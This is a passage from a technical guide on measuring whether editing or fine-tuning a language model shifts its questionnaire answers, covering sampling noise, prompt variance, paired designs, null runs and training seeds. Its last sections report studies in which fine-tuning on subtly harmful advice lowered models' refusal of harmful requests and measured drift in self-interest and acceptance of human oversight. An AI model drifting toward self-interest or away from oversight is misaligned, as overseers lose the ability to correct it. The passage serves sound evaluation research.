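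The five probabilities, like those of the option letters in opinion surveys, are meaningful only if the model would usually begin its reply with one of the digits. The evaluator should record the sum of the probabilities before rescaling them to add up to one, and compare that sum between the arms.

The method does not work well when the model reasons before answering. The probabilities apply only to the reasoning that precedes them, and another attempt might lead to a different answer. The evaluator can sample several pieces of reasoning and average the probabilities after each, but this removes only the randomness in the final digit. Some commercial services return no probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens, so the evaluator has to sample answers instead.

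Fixing the sampler's random seed is a poor substitute. It makes a run easier to repeat, but Wang calls it brittle because it works only on exactly the same model, and an edit changes the model. In a long reply, one different token is enough to make the two arms continue in unrelated ways, even if they use the same random numbers.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Even if an evaluator accepts the distortions of temperature 0, the answers may not repeat, because rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by asking a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The responses included 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued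 with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation in a model's outputs to changes in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Many engineers instead blame the parallel processors in a graphics chip, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result was identical.

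To test this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for running language models, so evaluators who run their own servers can use it. The approach makes answers repeatable, but when two answers are nearly tied, a model at temperature 0 still gives the same one every time.

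Differences in hardware can change a model's scores as well as its text. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups with the common 16-bit number format BF16, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The paper is an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and its first author is Jiayi Yuan, not the Yuan who tested GPT-4o with personas.

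The nine points are an extreme case because the test had only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and the model wrote thousands of tokens before answering. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The two models without reasoning had standard deviations below two points on both tests. One-digit questionnaire answers should vary even less.

Differences between servers remain when sampling at a higher temperature, but averaging over repeated samples reduces them. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled answers per problem at temperature 0.7, the standard deviation across setups was between 0.6 and 1.7 points in BF16. They attribute most of this variation to rounding. But the standard deviations for the two reasoning models were still about 0.9 and 1.2 points with 32-bit arithmetic, so ordinary sampling probably explains much of it. They recommend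 several sampled runs with error bars, or 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature 0.

Probabilities read directly from the model also vary between setups. In one of their examples, a token had a probability of 49.8% on one setup and 46.6% on another, which put it just behind the competing token. On a questionnaire item, a shift of three percentage points between neighbouring answers would move the expected answer by 0.03. This is small compared with 0.15, but if one arm always runs on a different server, the shift could recur on many items and would not average out.

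### Running both arms under the same conditions

The evaluator should run both arms on the same server, with the same number format and software version. Kaplan did this by loading each base model and its fine-tuned versions side by side. This matters because the unmodified model's readings differed by up to about three percentage points between server instances.

The evaluator should also alternate calls between the unedited and edited models, sending each prompt to both in succession and choosing at random which goes first. Changes in server load then affect both models about equally. If the unedited model instead answers during a busy afternoon and the edited one overnight, any effect of load becomes part of the measured shift. If the server can hold only one model at a time, short alternating blocks are the next best option.

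An evaluator using a commercial service cannot choose the hardware, but can alternate calls between the arms and record which model answered each one. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) recorded both the model name requested and the name the provider returned for every call. If the provider switches one arm to a new version partway through, this record may reveal the change, and the evaluator can repeat the affected pairs.

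## Calculating the smallest shift a design can detect

Once the two arms run under the same conditions, the evaluator has to choose how many items, prompt versions and repeated answers to use. These choices determine the standard error of the shift, and the minimum detectable shift is 2.8 times that error. Collecting more answers is the easiest way to reduce the error, but it soon stops helping. With the inputs used in the example below, a design with a single prompt version can't reliably detect a true shift smaller than 0.28, however many answers it collects, while a design with 40 items and 12 versions can detect a shift of 0.13.

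### The variance of a paired shift

Suppose both arms answer n items under the same V prompt versions, K times each. For every combination of item and version, the evaluator subtracts the unedited model's average answer from the edited model's, after reverse scoring. Each of these differences is a sum:

difference = true shift + version effect + item effect + combination effect + sampling noise

The version effect is how much more or less the edit moves all the items under one version than it does on average. If an edit raises agreeableness by 0.25 with lettered options and 0.05 with numbered ones, the average is 0.15 and the version effects are +0.10 and −0.10. The variance of these effects across versions is a. The edit also moves some items more than others under every version, and the variance of these item effects is b. The combination effect is an unusual shift in one item under one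 version, and its variance is c. The variance of a single arm's answers to one fixed prompt is s. Averaging K answers reduces it to s/K, and subtracting one arm from the other doubles it to 2s/K.

The measured shift is the average of all the differences. If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add up:

variance of the shift = a/V + b/n + c/(nV) + 2s/(nVK)

A version effect is the same for every item, so the first term is divided only by V, and adding items doesn't reduce it. An item effect recurs in every version, so only more items reduce the second term. Combination effects differ from cell to cell, so they average out over all n × V cells. Sampling noise differs in every answer, so it is the only part that repeated answers reduce.

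The first three variances measure variation in the edit's effect, not in the scores themselves, so *a* is zero when each wording shifts the scores in both arms by the same amount.

How the evaluator builds the versions also affects a and c. Instructions, option labels and scale direction apply to the whole questionnaire, so their effects go mostly into a. The effects of item wordings drawn separately for each version go mostly into c, which shrinks as either items or versions are added. This is another reason to draw the wordings separately.

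If a judge model scores free-text replies, the calculation needs another term, because judges may differ in how they react to the edited model's style. This term is the variance in that reaction between judges, divided by the number of judges. A claim about a training method, rather than one edited model, needs a term for the variance between training runs, divided by the number of models trained.

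### The agreeableness example

The example uses four invented variances: a = 0.01, b = 0.04, c = 0.09 and s = 0.25. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

The value of s is plausible. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched in 70.5% of the valid pairs. If all the other pairs differed by one step, s would be about 0.15, and larger differences would raise it.

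The table shows the four terms for four designs.

| Items | Versions | Answers to each prompt | Answers per arm | a/V | b/n | c/(nV) | 2s/(nVK) | Standard error | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0040 | 0.0090 | 0.0500 | 0.270 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 1 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 | 0.116 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 300 | 0.0017 | 0.0040 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 | 0.094 | 0.26 |
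| 40 | 12 | 5 | 2,400 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.047 | 0.13 |

Only the last design can reliably detect a true shift of 0.15. The other three have detection thresholds of 0.53, 0.23 and 0.18, so an observed shift of 0.15 would not even be statistically significant in them.

The second design uses almost seven times as many answers as the third, but its minimum detectable shift is larger. Its 50 answers per prompt nearly eliminate the sampling noise, and most of the remaining error comes from using only one version. With one version, the variance cannot fall below 0.01, so the standard error is at least 0.1 and the minimum detectable shift is at least 0.28.

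Having only ten items also limits the smallest shift the design can detect. Even with unlimited versions and answers, b/n stays at 0.004, which gives a minimum detectable shift of 0.18, so the scale cannot reliably detect a rise of 0.15 in agreeableness in general. The 300-item IPIP questionnaire has 60 items per trait, and the evaluator could use 40 of those, half positively keyed and half negatively keyed.

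If the claim is only about the ten items on the original scale, their effects are part of the true shift and the b/n term disappears. Twenty versions with two answers each (400 answers per arm) can then detect a shift as small as 0.13. For a claim about agreeableness in general, the smallest shift the same design can detect is 0.22.

A design with 40 items, 20 versions of each item and one answer per version needs only 800 answers per arm but can also detect a shift of 0.13, because adding new versions reduces the error more than repeating the same ones. This smaller number of answers depends on having 20 good versions of each item, which people need time to write and check.

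When every variance term shrinks together, halving the minimum detectable shift takes four times as much data. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in language models' stored memories, compared 172 pairs and could detect differences down to about 0.033. The observed difference was 0.009, and detecting a true effect of that size would have taken roughly 10 to 15 times as many pairs.

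### The cost of using different versions before and after

The formula applies only if both arms receive the same items and versions. Otherwise the ordinary prompt sensitivity of each arm no longer cancels.

Suppose that changing the version moves each arm's score with a variance of 0.05. This is a standard deviation of 0.22, close to the 0.24 measured for Qwen-2.5-7B. The value of a then depends on the correlation between the two arms' reactions to each version:

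a = 2 × 0.05 × (1 − correlation)

A correlation of 0.9 gives the value of a used in the example, 0.01. If the evaluator writes new versions for the edited model, the correlation is zero and a rises to 0.10. The smallest shift that the design with 40 items, 12 versions and five answers can detect then rises from 0.13 to 0.28. Getting back to 0.13 would take about 85 versions in each arm. That estimate is optimistic, because different wordings would also increase c.

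If an evaluator uses one version of the prompt before the model is edited and a different version after, the minimum detectable shift cannot fall below 0.89. An evaluator who improves the prompt between the two measurements should therefore also test the unedited model with the new prompt.

Miller gives a formula for the benefit of pairing that needs only each arm's standard error and the correlation between their scores on the same questions:

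paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

If both standard errors are 0.10, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 when the scores are uncorrelated, 0.10 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.045 when it is 0.9. Sampling noise lowers the correlation between observed scores, so pairing and repeated answers work best together.

In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a programming test, averaging repeated answers with pairing lowers the detection threshold for a typical pair of models from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Without pairing, averaging lowers it only from 11 points to 8.

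Wang also found that on many tests with right and wrong answers, the paired standard error for a typical pair of models, with one answer per question, is close to √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. An evaluator planning a yes-or-no opinion survey could use this formula as a first guess before collecting paired data. With 100 questions and 65% "yes", the formula gives a minimum detectable shift of about 13 percentage points. Wang tested it only on measures of correctness and did not account for related questions, so an estimate from a pilot should replace this guess as soon as possible.

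### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller works out the number of questions needed to detect a chosen difference δ between two models:

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) ÷ δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The two σ² terms are the models' sampling variances, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers they give to each question. If the evaluator uses a single prompt version and ignores its overall effect, ω² equals b + c and Miller's formula matches the one above. The terms divided by V extend Miller's formula to several prompt versions.

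Miller's worked example has 198 questions scored from 0 to 1, with ω² = 1/9 and a sampling variance of 1/6 for each model. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6 points.

Those figures use a slightly wrong value for ω². Miller derives ω² = 1/9 by assuming that two models' expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is then 1/12, so a correlation of 0.5 gives ω² = 1/12; getting 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. With 1/12, the minimum detectable differences become 12.9 and 6.8 points, and repeated answers help slightly more.

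In another example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions even without sampling noise, and recommends that new tests contain at least 1,000. With the corrected value of ω², the number is 727. An edited model should resemble its original much more closely than two unrelated models would, and if their question scores had a correlation of 0.95, 73 questions would be enough. Whether a trait questionnaire needs dozens or hundreds of items therefore depends heavily on how evenly the edit affects them.

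When differences between items are the only source of error, the minimum detectable shift is 2.8 standard deviations of the paired differences, divided by √n. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as survey respondents, reports minimums of 0.28 standard deviations for 100 pairs and 0.34 for 67 items, consistent with this formula. With ten items, the minimum would be about 0.89. Correcting for comparisons among 37 models raised the paper's minimum for 100 pairs from 0.28 to 0.48, so evaluators who plan to test several traits or models should allow for the correction when choosing a sample size.

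Benchmarks with shared questions can also be too small for the comparisons people make. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes reporting the number of questions used divided by the number needed to detect a chosen difference, so a ratio below 1 means the test is too small. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of the 40 displayed rankings of one model above another did not meet the paper's standard. The ratio can be misleading for a questionnaire with one prompt version if it counts only items. In the running example, adding items would never be enough to detect a shift of 0.15 with one prompt version.

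### Why paraphrases are not independent items

Suppose an evaluator writes 12 versions of the ten agreeableness items, collects five answers to each and treats the result as 120 separate questions. With the example's inputs, the average difference on each question has a variance of:

0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.50 ÷ 5 = 0.24

The data contain only ten items, so the correct standard error is 0.080 and the minimum detectable shift is 0.22, which is too large to detect a rise of 0.15. Dividing by 120 gives a standard error of 0.045 and a minimum detectable shift of 0.13, which makes the design seem able to detect that rise.

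Dividing every source of variance by 120 is a mistake. If the edit has an unusually large effect on "Insult people", all 12 paraphrases of that item will tend to show it, so they provide good evidence about that item but little about the rest of the trait. Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster. Treating the five answers to each prompt as independent makes the estimated error even smaller, because it divides the same variance by 600.

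Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for clusters. On MGSM, where each mathematics question appears in several languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. Translations resemble paraphrases because the underlying question stays the same. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. These are standard errors for a single model's score. In a paired comparison, the correction depends on how similarly the edit affects the questions within a cluster.

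The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of m equally correlated observations, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation within a cluster

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of programming assistance, collected 13 pairs of results on each of 36 tasks, or 468 pairs in total. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and outcome, so the 468 pairs were equivalent to between 38 and 195 independent pairs. The original sample-size calculation had treated every pair as independent, and the paper acknowledges that its statistical power depends on the 36 tasks.

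*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python package that can handle part of the correction. Its cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result. If each item is a cluster, all its paraphrases and repeated answers stay together. The bootstrap still misses the version effects, because every item appears under the same versions and so every resample contains the same effects.

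Items and versions form two overlapping sets of clusters. When both arms answer every item under every version, the evaluator can account for both with:

variance of the shift = variance of the version averages ÷ V + variance of the item averages ÷ n − R ÷ (nV)

A version average is the mean difference between the arms under one version, and an item average is the mean difference on one item. R is the variance left in the table of differences after removing both sets of averages. Subtracting R ÷ (nV) avoids counting the combination effects and sampling noise twice.

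With few versions, even this estimate can understate the error. Messing found in simulations that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time when a design used about three prompts. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the estimated variances, raised that rate to about 95%. The multiplier of 2.8 is also slightly too low. If all the error came from 12 versions and the evaluator had to estimate its size from them, the multiplier would be about 3.1. The smallest shift the last design in the table could detect would then be 0.146, barely less than the shift in the example.

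### How much of the error comes from the prompt

Messing divided the error in several language model evaluations into similar parts and added terms for judge models and temperature. Naive standard errors, which leave out some of these terms, were 53% to 70% too small, so the actual standard errors were about two to three times as large.

Prompt wording nevertheless accounted for little of the variance. Its share was under 0.5% on AILuminate, a safety benchmark where disagreement between judges dominated, and 2.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where differences between questions dominated. The paper's April 2026 version gives 4% for AILuminate and 0.5% for MMLU, so the exact values are uncertain, but all of them are small.

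A small share of the variance can be a large part of the error in an average. In the April version, differences between MMLU questions account for 43.4% of the variance in individual answers. Averaging over Messing's 200 questions reduces this to about 0.2% of the original variance. The prompt accounts for 0.5%, which does not shrink if there is only one prompt, so it contributes more than twice as much as the questions to the error in the final score. In the running example, the version effect likewise makes up only 1.6% of the variance of a single difference, but it prevents any design with one version from detecting a shift below 0.28.

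Adding items can therefore make a result more misleading. In a simulation with one prompt, one judge and one temperature, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from the spread between items alone. With more items, the share of these intervals that contained the true value fell from 42% to 7%, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the prompt, judge and temperature remained. Varying the prompts raised the share to about 55%, and varying the judges as well raised it to about 85%.

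Prompt effects are probably larger in questionnaires than in these benchmarks. An MMLU question has one correct answer, which a capable model can find under most wordings, whereas the choice between 4 and 5 on an agreeableness item depends on how the model uses the scale. If a new prompt changes how the model uses the scale, it can affect many items at once. Benchmarks also tend to have hundreds or thousands of questions, while a trait scale may have ten.

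Messing's prompts were also quite similar, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them as rephrasings of a single instruction, and Messing treats the estimates as lower bounds. Messing excluded a faulty prompt that would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. An evaluator can vary more in a questionnaire. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) combined five options for each of four prompt components, including item wording and option labels, to produce 625 prompts for every combination of persona and item. Those 625 prompts contain only five sets of option labels, so the effect of the labels averages out over just five choices.

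The prompt could also matter less when testing an edit than these shares suggest. Messing analysed individual scores, and notes that an overall prompt effect cancels out in comparisons between models. A light edit may leave *a* close to zero, while one that changes how the model reads the answer scale could make *a* large. Its size for a particular edit and questionnaire can't be determined from published benchmark shares.

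### Estimating the four variances in a pilot

A pilot is a small trial run that measures the variances before the main test. It has to include both the edited and unedited models, because a, b and c describe how the edit's effect varies. A pilot with only the unedited model would measure just that model's sampling variance and general sensitivity to prompts.

For a first look, Messing recommends at least 30 items, two prompt versions and three answers to each prompt, or 180 answers in total, which is enough to identify the largest source of variance. To get usable estimates of each source, Messing recommends three versions and five answers to each prompt, or 450 in total. With three versions, the average bias in the estimated prompt variance is below 4%, but individual estimates still vary too much, so ten versions remain the minimum for a questionnaire.

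The calculation starts with the table of differences between the arms. Suppose a pilot uses ten items, ten versions and two answers to each prompt. The example's inputs would produce the values below on average.

| Quantity from the pilot | Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between repeated answers in one arm, averaged over prompts | 0.25 | None needed | s = 0.25 |
| R, the variance left after removing item and version averages | 0.34 | 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 ÷ 2 | c = 0.09 |
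| Variance of the ten version averages | 0.044 | 0.044 − 0.34 ÷ 10 | a = 0.01 |
| Variance of the ten item averages | 0.074 | 0.074 − 0.34 ÷ 10 | b = 0.04 |

If the two arms have different sampling variances, the evaluator replaces 2s with their sum. To calculate R, the evaluator squares the remaining differences, adds them up and divides by (n − 1) × (V − 1), which is 81 here.

The subtractions correct for noise, which makes the averages differ even if the edit has the same effect under every version. Without its correction, a would appear to be 0.044, more than four times its real value. Wang reports a similar problem on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With five answers per question, leaving out the correction produced a typical error of about 70% in the estimated variance between questions, and even 2,000 resampled questions did not fix it.

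If half the versions reverse the answer scale by design, the evaluator should calculate the variance of the version averages separately within each half and then average the two variances. Every balanced design uses both directions equally often, so the difference between them adds no random error to the overall shift.

Borrowing variances from another model is risky. In Messing's simulations, predictions of a noisier model's error based on a less noisy model's variances were off by 55% to 59%, and predictions in the other direction were off by 127% to 154%. Borrowed variances led to the wrong choice of what to add first, such as items or prompts, only 9% to 13% of the time. Variances from an earlier edit of a similar model can therefore help the evaluator choose the kind of design, but the final numbers should come from a pilot on the actual pair.

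The evaluator should choose the target shift independently of the pilot's result, because a small pilot can easily overestimate the shift, and a main test planned around an overestimate would be too small. It is safer to write down the smallest shift that would matter, here 0.15, and calculate the variances without looking at the average difference.

This pilot of ten items and ten versions gives only a rough estimate of a, which would typically be off by about 0.02, twice the true value, and could be negative. Planning with a = 0 would then suggest that one version is enough. The evaluator should instead repeat the calculation with a larger but still plausible value. With 40 items and five answers to each prompt, eight versions are enough to detect a shift of 0.15 if a is 0.01, but 19 are needed if a is 0.03.

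## Running the model against itself

The calculations in the previous section assume that both arms are run under the same conditions and scored the same way. An evaluator can test these assumptions with null runs, which compare a model with itself. A null run shows how far the score moves when nothing has changed, and it can expose software faults that would otherwise look like effects of the edit. It doesn't include the randomness of training or how the edit's effect varies between items, so the evaluator has to measure those separately.

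### Two runs of each arm

Suppose each arm answers the ten agreeableness items under twenty prompt versions, twice each. The first answers to these 200 prompts form one run, and the second answers form another. The unedited model scores 3.92 in one run and 3.88 in the other. If single answers have a variance of 0.25, the standard error of the difference between runs is √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or 0.05, so the observed difference of 0.04 is ordinary noise. A difference of 0.20 would be four standard errors, and the evaluator would need to look for a cause, such as a software update between the runs.

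The second run should have the same role as the edited model in the real comparison. It should alternate with the first run on the same server, and the same program should score its answers.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, explains that the expected difference between two runs of the same model is exactly zero because the runs are independent draws from the same distribution and therefore interchangeable. This holds however biased the judge is. In that study, an unmodified model answered 220 prompts twice, and a judge model rated both sets of replies from 1 to 7. The average ratings differed by 0.05, well within the noise.

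A null run can miss bias in the judge. A judge that favours long replies will favour them equally in both runs, so the null run will still come out near zero. But if the edited model writes longer replies, the bias will raise its score.

The evaluator also needs to convert the spread of the null runs before applying it to the real comparison. In the example, the real comparison averages both answers to each prompt, so its sampling error is 0.035 instead of 0.05. Even 0.035 is too small for most claims, because a null run involves no edit and so contains none of the variation in the edit's effect across items and versions. The table uses the variances assumed in the previous section.

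| Sources of error included | Standard error of the shift | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only, as in a null run | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| Sampling and prompt versions | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Sampling, prompt versions and choice of items | 0.079 | 0.154 |

The observed shift of 0.15 is more than twice the threshold set by the null run alone. It also exceeds the threshold for a claim about these ten items, but falls just short of the threshold for a claim about agreeableness in general.

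Noise can differ between conditions, so a trait evaluation needs a separate null run for each persona and reasoning setting. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report changes to their own computation. For every combination of model, benchmark and intervention type, it includes "sham runs" with no intervention. A model that always reports a change would be right in every real run but wrong in every sham run, so it would get no credit for detecting anything.

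### Shuffling and resampling the answers

One null run gives only one difference, but a permutation test creates many null comparisons from the answers the evaluator already has. If the edit changed nothing, the labels "edited" and "unedited" are interchangeable, so the evaluator can shuffle them repeatedly, recalculate the shift each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the observed one.

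Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use this method to test whether replies change in meaning when someone changes the prompt or the model. They collect equal numbers of replies before and after the change and measure how similar the replies are within the original set and between the two sets. They then pool the replies, split them at random into two new sets, and repeat the calculation. The p-value is:

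p = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one) ÷ (1 + all shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles produces a difference at least as large as the observed one, p is 0.001. Shuffling requires no new replies, which saves money because calling the model is usually the main cost.

Their measure of similarity doesn't show the direction of a change, so an evaluator testing agreeableness should instead recalculate the shift in the score after each shuffle. Swapping answers between the arms within each prompt tests whether the edit changed the answers to these particular prompts. For a claim about agreeableness in general, the evaluator should swap all the answers to an item together, which reverses the sign of that item's shift.

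Suppose the shifts on the ten items are +0.45, +0.35, +0.30, +0.25, +0.20, +0.15, +0.10, 0, −0.10 and −0.20, which average 0.15. Each sign can stay or flip, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and a computer can try them all. In 60 of them, the average is at least 0.15 away from zero, so p is 60 ÷ 1,024, or 0.059. The rise narrowly misses the 5% level because three of the ten items did not go up. The test assumes that if the edit had no general effect, each item would be equally likely to shift up or down by the same amount.

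The cluster bootstrap from the previous section gives an interval instead of a p-value. Neither it nor swapping whole items accounts for differences between prompt versions, so the evaluator still needs the variance formula that covers both items and versions.

### Checking the software, the training and the test itself

Other controls change one more part of the procedure but leave out the effect under study. The last control in the table instead adds an effect that the test should detect.

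| Control | What differs from the reference | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same arm, run twice on one server | Only random sampling and scoring | Sampling noise, or a fault in the analysis |
| The same arm on another server | Hardware and software as well | Variation between servers |
| Unedited weights in the edited model's software | The code that applies the edit | A fault in that code |
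| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | Training without the content of interest | An effect of fine-tuning itself |
| The same edit with another seed | The randomness of training | Variation between training runs |
| A known effect | A change of known direction and size | Whether the test is sensitive enough |

To test software, Kaplan used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. The replies pass through a lot of extra code, but under the standard rule for accepting tokens they have the same probabilities as the full model's own, apart from rounding, so their quality should be the same. During development, this control exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

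The evaluator can run a similar control for an edit that adds a vector to the model's activations by running the editing code with the vector set to zero. For a fine-tune that adds a small set of weights, the evaluator can load those weights with every value set to zero.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the training examples are unrelated to that behaviour. In Kaplan's study of disposition drift, the unmodified Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests with reasoning on. A copy trained on correct medical advice refused 79%, and one trained on subtly harmful advice refused 62%. If we compared only the last copy with the unmodified model, we would attribute the whole 25-point fall to the harmful advice, although fine-tuning itself might account for about 9 points. Those 9 points were within the noise because the test used only 35 requests, but with reasoning off, training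 on correct advice reduced the refusal rate by 31 points.

Fraser and colleagues used a different control: they fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to the training questions. That model fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than copies trained on answers written by people, so most of the damage came from the new content rather than the training process. For the extraversion edit, a suitable control would be to fine-tune the model on the same number of similar conversations, with replies that are neither extraverted nor introverted.

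A test that never reports a difference would pass every comparison of a model against itself, so the evaluator also needs to try it on a known effect. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tested a program that describes how two models' replies differ. They used prompts to give a model one of 36 personas and repeated the test four times for each. In every run, the program produced at least one description that matched the persona. But a persona is a strong effect, and one match among as many as 35 descriptions counted as a success, so these results don't show that the program would detect a subtle edit.

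A known effect works better as a test when it is about as large as the shift the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose the unedited model scores 3.90 normally and 4.90 when prompted to be very warm. If the evaluator replaces a random 15% of the answers in one unedited run with the warm answers to the same prompts, the expected shift from the other unedited run is 0.15. Repeating the replacement several hundred times shows how often the analysis detects that shift.

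### One edited model or an editing method

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. They released 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Researchers can use these versions to check whether a finding holds for the procedure or only for one model.

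A claim about one edited model needs no other training runs, but broader claims need more controls.

| Claim | Controls needed |
|---|---|
| This edited model answers more agreeably than the original | Null runs of both arms, a software check and a known effect |
| Training this model to be extraverted makes it more agreeable | The controls above, plus several seeds for both the edit and a neutral fine-tune |
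| The method has this effect in language models generally | The controls above, repeated on several original models |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, show how much the seed can matter in a test of capability. They fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. They estimated that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. They had to abandon five earlier conclusions about which training data and methods worked better, because the score differences behind them were smaller than the gap between seeds.

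If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained only the copies that scored 76.2 and 76.4, the seed would have seemed almost irrelevant. A second training run can reveal a serious problem, but close agreement between two runs is only weak evidence that no problem exists. Even three runs leave a lot of uncertainty, since the standard deviation between their scores was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest difference between methods, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

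Some measures varied much more between seeds than others. All three copies reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of replies without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that agreeableness varies between seeds as much as a capability score does, and has to measure that variation directly.

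When several edited models share one original, the standard error for a claim about the method is:

√(measurement variance + variance between seeds ÷ number of edited models)

The measurement variance for the ten agreeableness items, with twenty versions and two answers to each prompt, is 0.0022. If variation between seeds adds a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented figure), the detection threshold is 0.18 with one edited model, 0.13 with three and 0.12 with five. A shift of 0.15 in one edited model would therefore be significant evidence about that model but not about the method. These thresholds are optimistic because they treat the variation between seeds as known.

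The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues estimates both sources of error together by randomly resampling the trained models and the test items. With only two or three models, it has little to resample. If the budget allows no more, the evaluator can at least report every seed's result. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used three seeds and reported the average bias and the direction of bias most of them shared.

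### Kaplan's measured noise floor

Kaplan's study of disposition drift combines most of these controls. It is a single-author preprint on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so its figures may not apply to larger models.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would turn down resources it did not need, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question had six paraphrases, giving 180 prompts per disposition. The test also included 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. The score is the percentage of aligned answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the models on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Every copy received the same amount of training, so those trained only on correct answers serve as a neutral reference.

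Every arm answered each prompt twice. On self-interest, the two runs of the same arm typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 of these comparisons, the number expected by chance. Forty comparisons are only a rough check, because intervals that wrongly excluded zero 10% of the time would still do so two or fewer times in about a fifth of sets of 40. Across self-interest, oversight and harmful requests, 3 of 120 intervals excluded zero, while about six would be expected by chance. This is better evidence that the intervals are not too narrow to account for sampling noise.

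The smallest detectable shift depended heavily on the model's starting score.

| Model | Aligned answers on self-interest | Minimum detectable shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | About 95% | About 3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | About 85% | 6.5 to 8 |
| Llama | About 63% | 8 to 11 |

Part of the reason is that a yes-or-no answer has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an aligned answer. The variance is about 0.05 when p is 95%, 0.13 when it is 85% and 0.23 when it is 63%. Detecting a shift of 5 points in Llama or in Qwen without reasoning would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

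The classifier, the model that sorted the replies, accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. At 16%, a perfectly consistent classifier would reduce the standard error by about 8%, whereas doubling the number of questions would reduce it by 29%. But Kaplan estimated the classifier's share by having it score the same replies again at temperature 0. This measures how consistent the classifier is, not how much it would disagree with another judge, so the choice of judge could still matter.

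Correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, at which point the 360 replies from one arm were worth about 120 independent ones. The increase was largest where training had shifted the answers most, and close to zero when Qwen was reasoning and its answers hardly shifted. The variance formula predicts this pattern, since all the paraphrases of a question share the edit's effect on it. Null runs contain no such effect, so they cannot be used to estimate the correlation.

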